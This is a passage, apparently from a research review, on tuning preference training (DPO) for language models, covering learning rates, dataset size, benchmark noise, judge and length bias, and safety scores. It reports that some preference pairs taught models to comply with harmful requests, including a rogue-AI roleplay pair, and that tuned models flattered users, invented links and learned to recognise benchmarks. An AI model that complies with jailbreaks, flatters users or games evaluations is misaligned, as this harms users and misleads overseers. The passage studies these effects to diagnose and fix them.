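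The shorter UltraFeedback runs may explain part of this. At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate was four times as high on UltraFeedback as on the Olmo 3 pairs, and UltraFeedback runs had a little under a quarter as many updates, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was nearly equal for the two datasets. The two Tülu 3 mixes show a similar pattern, but the match could be a coincidence, because the two best rates, 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶, are the lowest and highest in the shared grid. The best β also changed. Training on a random 60,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs would show how much of these changes came from dataset size alone.

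The study also trained only one model per setting, so close rankings may be noise. Many of the winning settings are at the edge of the grid, so the true best values may lie outside it. Regret measures position within the tested range rather than points lost, so a regret of 1 could be trivial if all nine settings did about equally well. Two datasets also can't show how often preferences reverse like this. In a much narrower case, Feng and Yang found that learning rate and β made only modest differences when training GPT-2 to recognise equivalent questions, a task it had already learned well in SFT.

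Settings also transferred poorly between model sizes. The best shared setting for the 1.7B model was almost the worst for the 4B model, with a regret of 0.997, so a developer can't safely tune on a small model and reuse the result on a larger one. A short run on the target model was more informative. After 600 updates, about 30% of a full run, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90.

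### A recipe that failed on a different architecture

The same pairs can change from harmful to helpful when developers alter a part of training unrelated to preferences. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Instella-MoE has 64 experts and uses six per token, along with two that process every token. After SFT, the team trained it on 150,000 of the pairs that Ai2 made for Olmo 3 Think, with the same learning rate and β that Ai2 used for its 7B model.

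This lowered accuracy below that of the SFT checkpoint, although the same recipe had not done so with a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Liu and colleagues traced the failure to load balancing, which keeps the router from overusing some experts. One of its two mechanisms adjusts a bias on each expert's score by 0.001 at every update. That step size suited pretraining, but it was 12,500 times the DPO learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸. Over about 440 updates, a bias could shift by as much as 0.44 while the weights barely moved.

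The router's top-ranked expert differed from the SFT model's choice for 54% of tokens with load balancing on and 5% with it off. With it off, DPO raised the average over twelve benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7. AlpacaEval 2 rose by 5.9 points and LiveCodeBench by 4.7, while IFEval fell by 4.4. If Liu and colleagues had stopped after the first attempt, they might have blamed the preference pairs for the poor result. They switched off both load-balancing mechanisms together, so their comparison doesn't show which one caused the problem.

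### Dataset size against learning rate in SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* compares the effects of dataset size and settings on one model, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. The developers made preference pairs by running Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B on Tülu 3's preference prompts. They trained with APO-zero, a variant of DPO that had done best in their comparison of losses.

Performance stayed stable across most of the range tested, from 2,000 to 340,000 pairs. With extended reasoning switched on, it dropped beyond 100,000 pairs, about where AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores had peaked for Olmo 3 Instruct. But this drop was smaller than the drops from changing the learning rate. In reasoning mode, learning rates above about a tenth of the SFT rate lowered scores, and β values below 0.1 left the model worse than after SFT.

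This is the most direct evidence that the learning rate can matter more than the number of pairs. It also shows that a few thousand pairs can provide much of the benefit, at least when two models write all of them. But the playbook doesn't mention retuning the learning rate for each dataset size, so longer training may have caused the drop beyond 100,000 pairs. Hugging Face used 169,000 pairs for the final model and concluded that smaller sets would be enough for early experiments.

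### What a fair test of more data requires

A fair test must retune the settings at every dataset size, trying at least several learning rates and, if the budget allows, several values of β. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the experimenter should extend the range before drawing a conclusion. Ettinger and colleagues came close with Olmo 3 by sweeping the learning rate along with the number of pairs, though they kept β at 5 and fixed everything else. Geng and colleagues tried three learning rates and two values of β when they compared their 21 Qwen datasets, but those datasets were all the same size.

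Each dataset size also needs the same number of tried settings. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of nine equally good runs will look about 0.7 points better than it really is. A researcher who tries nine settings on the large dataset and one on the small dataset could report that 0.7 as a benefit of more data. Repeating the chosen setting with new random seeds removes most of this error, provided that the seeds actually change the runs. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a software fault at first made supposedly different runs process the data in the same order, so most of them gave identical scores.

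A well-funded laboratory could afford such a test. In the Mahadik study, each 8B run on the Olmo 3 pairs took about 105 GPU-hours. At that rate, testing 65,000, 130,000 and 260,000 pairs at three learning rates, with three seeds each, would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, not counting evaluation. Dropping the worst settings based on early checkpoints could save compute, but those checkpoints couldn't replace the runs on smaller datasets.

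Training small models with a very low learning rate may be a way to compare datasets of equal size using less compute. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that, for pretraining data, this method ranked 23 data recipes in much the same order as full tuning did. Nobody has shown that it works for preference pairs. It would also be a poor way to find out how many pairs are too many, since a model that barely changes is unlikely to over-optimise.

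The tuned results would also show why a larger dataset helps or stops helping. If the best learning rate falls as the dataset grows while the best score stays level, the extra pairs mainly lengthen training. If the best score keeps rising after tuning, the new pairs contain something the old ones lacked.

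## How far the benchmark scores can be trusted

Careful tuning makes a comparison between two preference datasets fairer, but the scores can still be misleading. They vary from run to run, and judge models tend to give higher scores to long answers. Developers also use some of the benchmarks they report to choose their data.

### Noise between repeated runs

Training a model twice on the same data gives different results if the random seed changes. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with five seeds, their 8B model's average score varied by 0.3 points, from 59.8 to 60.1. Their 70B model varied by 2.6 points across three seeds, with averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. They kept the best run at each size, so the published 70B SFT score is about a point above the three-run mean.

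The table compares these ranges with differences between preference datasets in Tülu 3.

| Comparison | Difference in average score | Range across SFT seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, final mix and UltraFeedback | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 8B, best and worst of the trial mixes | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 8B, two entries for the same mix | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 8B, best and worst of five judges | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 70B, final mix and UltraFeedback | 3.3 | 2.6 |
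| 70B, two mixes at their best learning rates | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Every difference at 8B is larger than the seed range, including the one-point gap between two entries that list the same sources. That gap is either a misprint or a sign that DPO results vary more between runs than SFT results do across seeds. If it is noise, the difference between judges could be noise too, and so could the ranking of mixes a few tenths of a point apart.

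At 70B, only the gain over UltraFeedback is larger than the seed range, and even that gain is uncertain. The three seeds have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so two equally good recipes, run once each, would differ by more than 3.7 points about 5% of the time.

The variation in scores across SFT seeds is an imperfect guide to the variation across DPO seeds. The 8B preference runs all start from one SFT checkpoint and make one pass at a tenth of the SFT learning rate, so they have less room to diverge. However, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* measured DPO directly and found a standard deviation of 2.3 points on GSM8K for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though larger models may vary less. If twelve benchmarks each had independent errors of that size, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Comparing one run of each recipe could then establish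 a gain only if it were at least about 1.8 points.

By that standard, most of the differences between model pairs in the experiments by Curci and colleagues are too small to interpret. Their five two-model datasets raised Qwen2 1.5B's average score by 0.15 to 1.32 points. The 3.18-point gain from judged pairs is large enough to interpret, although two fifths of it came from IFEval.

More seeds can't remove errors caused by the way a benchmark extracts answers. Lambert and colleagues found that accepting several answer formats on MATH could raise a model's score by up to 10 points. On DeepMind Mathematics, changing the prompt raised Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's score from 21.2 to 54.7 but lowered an older Tülu model's from 21.7 to 13.6, so the gap between them grew from 0.5 points to 41. This matters for preference tuning because DPO can change how a model formats its answers.

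### How longer answers raise scores

Ettinger and colleagues describe a length bias in both kinds of preference pair used for Olmo 3. It can raise scores as follows.

1. LLM judges tend to prefer longer responses. Larger models also write longer responses, so labelling pairs by model size has the same effect.
2. The chosen responses are therefore longer. In a fifth of the judge-labelled pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For pairs labelled by model size, the figure was 564.
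3. DPO strengthens whatever separates chosen from rejected responses. If rejected responses often stop after 300 tokens and chosen ones continue to 850, the model learns to keep writing.
4. Another judge model then grades the longer answers on a benchmark and gives them higher scores.

Ettinger and colleagues wanted a concise assistant, so they limited the length difference between the two answers in each chat and multi-turn pair to 100 tokens. Staff who read the answers almost always preferred the shorter ones.

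This limit lowered mathematics scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. The scores of the model trained with the limit, which gave shorter responses, also rose more steadily during reinforcement learning, while runs from a higher-scoring checkpoint trained without it showed signs of instability earlier. A developer who compared the two datasets right after DPO would therefore have chosen the worse one for the full recipe.

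AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length by estimating what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It doesn't correct for other features that a judge may like, such as bold text and tables. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a Llama 3.1 8B model from learning such formatting during DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs. Their best methods returned formatting to about its post-SFT level with little loss of accuracy on Ai2's benchmarks, so the extra formatting was mostly unnecessary for the accuracy gains.

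### When similar models label the pairs and grade the answers

GPT-4o labelled most of Tülu 3's preference pairs, and a related model, GPT-4 Turbo, usually judges AlpacaEval 2. If both rate the same style highly, DPO will teach Tülu 3 that style and raise its AlpacaEval 2 score, whether or not people prefer the style. With AlpacaEval 2 excluded, the 8B model's average gain from DPO falls from 4.1 points to about 2.5.

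In the test of five judges on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, labels from the grader's own model family brought no visible advantage on AlpacaEval 2, at least with this little data. The models trained on GPT-4 Turbo's and GPT-4o's labels both scored 20.6, and the model trained on Llama 3.1 405B's labels scored 21.5. The test can't detect a preference that all five judges share, such as one for longer answers.

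Changing the benchmark made more difference. Lambert and colleagues built HREF, which covers eleven kinds of task and has human-written reference answers. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct judges most of the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct is the baseline that other models are compared with.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | HREF |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.2 | 38.5 |
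| Tülu 3 70B | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 33.4 | 45.6 |

Tülu 3 is ahead by 10 to 16 points on AlpacaEval 2 and behind by 3 to 6 on HREF. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the mix of tasks explains the reversal. The judges may also contribute, since AlpacaEval 2's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, could favour a model trained on GPT-4o's labels, and HREF's Llama judge could favour Llama models. HREF's verdicts matched the majority of human raters 69.4% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (67%), so there is no obvious reason to trust AlpacaEval 2 more.

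### Results on benchmarks the developers had not used

A developer who tries many datasets and keeps the one with the best scores is partly selecting for luck and for quirks of the benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside a second group of benchmarks and not looking at the scores on that group until they had finished development. The table shows how much DPO changed the score on one development benchmark and one unseen benchmark for each skill.

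| Development / unseen benchmark | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU / GPQA | +2.8 | −0.7 | +4.4 | +4.7 |
| BigBench-Hard / AGIEval | −2.1 | +5.6 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| MATH / DeepMind Mathematics | +10.5 | +0.7 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| HumanEval / BigCodeBench | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +10.8 |
| IFEval / IFEval-OOD | +8.3 | +6.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Average | +3.4 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +3.4 |

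The average gain carried over to the unseen benchmarks, but the gains on individual skills often didn't. Most of the 70B model's average gain on unseen benchmarks came from BigCodeBench, where the team used only 148 hard problems. The model went from solving about 18 of them to about 34. Without BigCodeBench, its average gain on unseen benchmarks would be about 1.5 points.

The clearest failure is in mathematics, where DPO added about 10 points on MATH at both model sizes but almost nothing on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues attribute the difference to formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the trained models also used LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, which disrupted their working and made their answers harder to extract. The models may therefore have improved more than their DeepMind Mathematics scores show.

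They also repeated their test of dataset size on the unseen benchmarks. More unique prompts raised the average there too, which is good evidence that new prompts help beyond the benchmarks that guided development. Mathematics was again the exception, with different trends on the two benchmarks.

Gains from supervised data can also be specific to a benchmark. Removing the persona prompts from the SFT mixture lowered IFEval by 19 points but left IFEval-OOD, which tests different constraints, essentially unchanged (from 17.6 to 18.0). Removing the mathematics data lowered MATH by 8 points and DeepMind Mathematics by 9, so the gain from that data did carry over to a second benchmark.

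Tülu 3's preference data includes 65,530 pairs whose prompts have constraints from the same list that IFEval uses. The final 8B model scores 82.4 on IFEval but 24.3 on IFEval-OOD, which uses new constraints. The gap doesn't prove overfitting, since the new constraints may be harder, but the two scores don't measure one general skill. In Olmo 3, DPO raised the 32B Instruct model's score on IFBench, an unseen test of the same kind, by 6.6 points, while its IFEval score barely changed.

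### Losses that an average hides

The safety score of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct fell from 92.1 to 88.9 at the DPO stage, even though its overall average rose by more than nine points. A safety score is also an average, so the result on one test can fall much further than the score does. The table shows the six tests behind Tülu 3's safety score.

| Safety test | 8B after SFT | 8B after DPO | 70B after SFT | 70B after DPO |
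|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 95.3 | 87.0 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 93.7 | 69.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 88.6 | 86.3 |

Do-Anything-Now places harmful requests inside well-known jailbreak prompts. The 70B model's score on it fell by almost 25 points, which lowers the safety score by about four points and the twelve-benchmark average by only a third of a point. XSTest scores rose at both model sizes. More than half of the XSTest prompts are harmless requests that look dangerous, so a model can improve its score by refusing less.

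A safety score can also fail to reflect a change in safety. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* tested Olmo 3 7B Instruct after each stage and found that SFT made the model safer and DPO made it less safe. But Ettinger and colleagues' safety score for the same model rose from 89.5 to 89.9 at the DPO stage.

Preference tuning may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on Tülu 3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3 after each stage of training. The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the preference-tuned checkpoints. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

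Three of those four increases were in Olmo 3. SmolLM3's scores stayed level or fell, even though the preference pairs for its reasoning mode came from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, as many of Olmo 3's did. So training on pairs from those models doesn't always make a model more sycophantic overall. But SmolLM3 had little room to rise on one test, because it already agreed with the user's opinion 91.8% of the time after SFT.

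### Tracing unwanted behaviour to particular pairs

Benchmarks catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for problems in the preference data instead. They used Olmo 3's open post-training data, Dolci, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs for the Instruct model.

1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's supervised data. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's internal activity into features. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as refusing a request.
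2. They grouped features that tend to be active together.
3. They ran the preference pairs through the model and recorded which groups were more active on the chosen responses than on the rejected ones. They predicted that DPO would strengthen those concepts.
4. They trained the model with DPO and compared its responses with those of the SFT model.

The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed (R² of 0.9). For behaviour tied to a particular kind of prompt, the figure was 58%. Such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. The test prompts came from Dolci, so these figures don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

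Some of the pairs taught the model to comply with harmful requests. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world and find a dealer. The chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. DPO made four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, more likely to comply with harmful requests, but also less likely to refuse harmless ones.

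The method also found behaviour that few people would think to test. After DPO, the Llama model added more web links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were invented. It praised users who sent nonsensical physics theories, and it readily wrote stories about fish dying from the smell of characters passing gas. It also got better at naming the benchmark a question came from, which is a reason for caution about its scores.

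In a September 2026 account of the work, Ai2 credited the open release of Olmo 3's data and checkpoints, which let the Goodfire team read individual pairs, change one part of the recipe and compare the result with the official models. Goodfire is building these techniques into a commercial product, so it has an interest in presenting them favorably.

Fixing the problems was harder than finding them. The most reliable fix for safety was to change the reward during DPO:

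r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Here s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted behaviour, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty raised refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently across the four models and kept much of DPO's gain in accuracy. Of the reductions in invented links, physics praise, odd stories and benchmark recognition, only the first was statistically reliable. Removing the fish stories from the preference pairs didn't fully eliminate the odd stories either, perhaps because the supervised data contained many more of them.

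Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* gives more direct evidence that particular pairs cause harm. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests that it previously refused. The researchers flagged the pairs responsible using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Retraining the model with those pairs removed reduced the behaviour by 63% without hurting general performance. Correcting the pairs instead, by swapping their chosen and rejected labels, reduced it by 78%.
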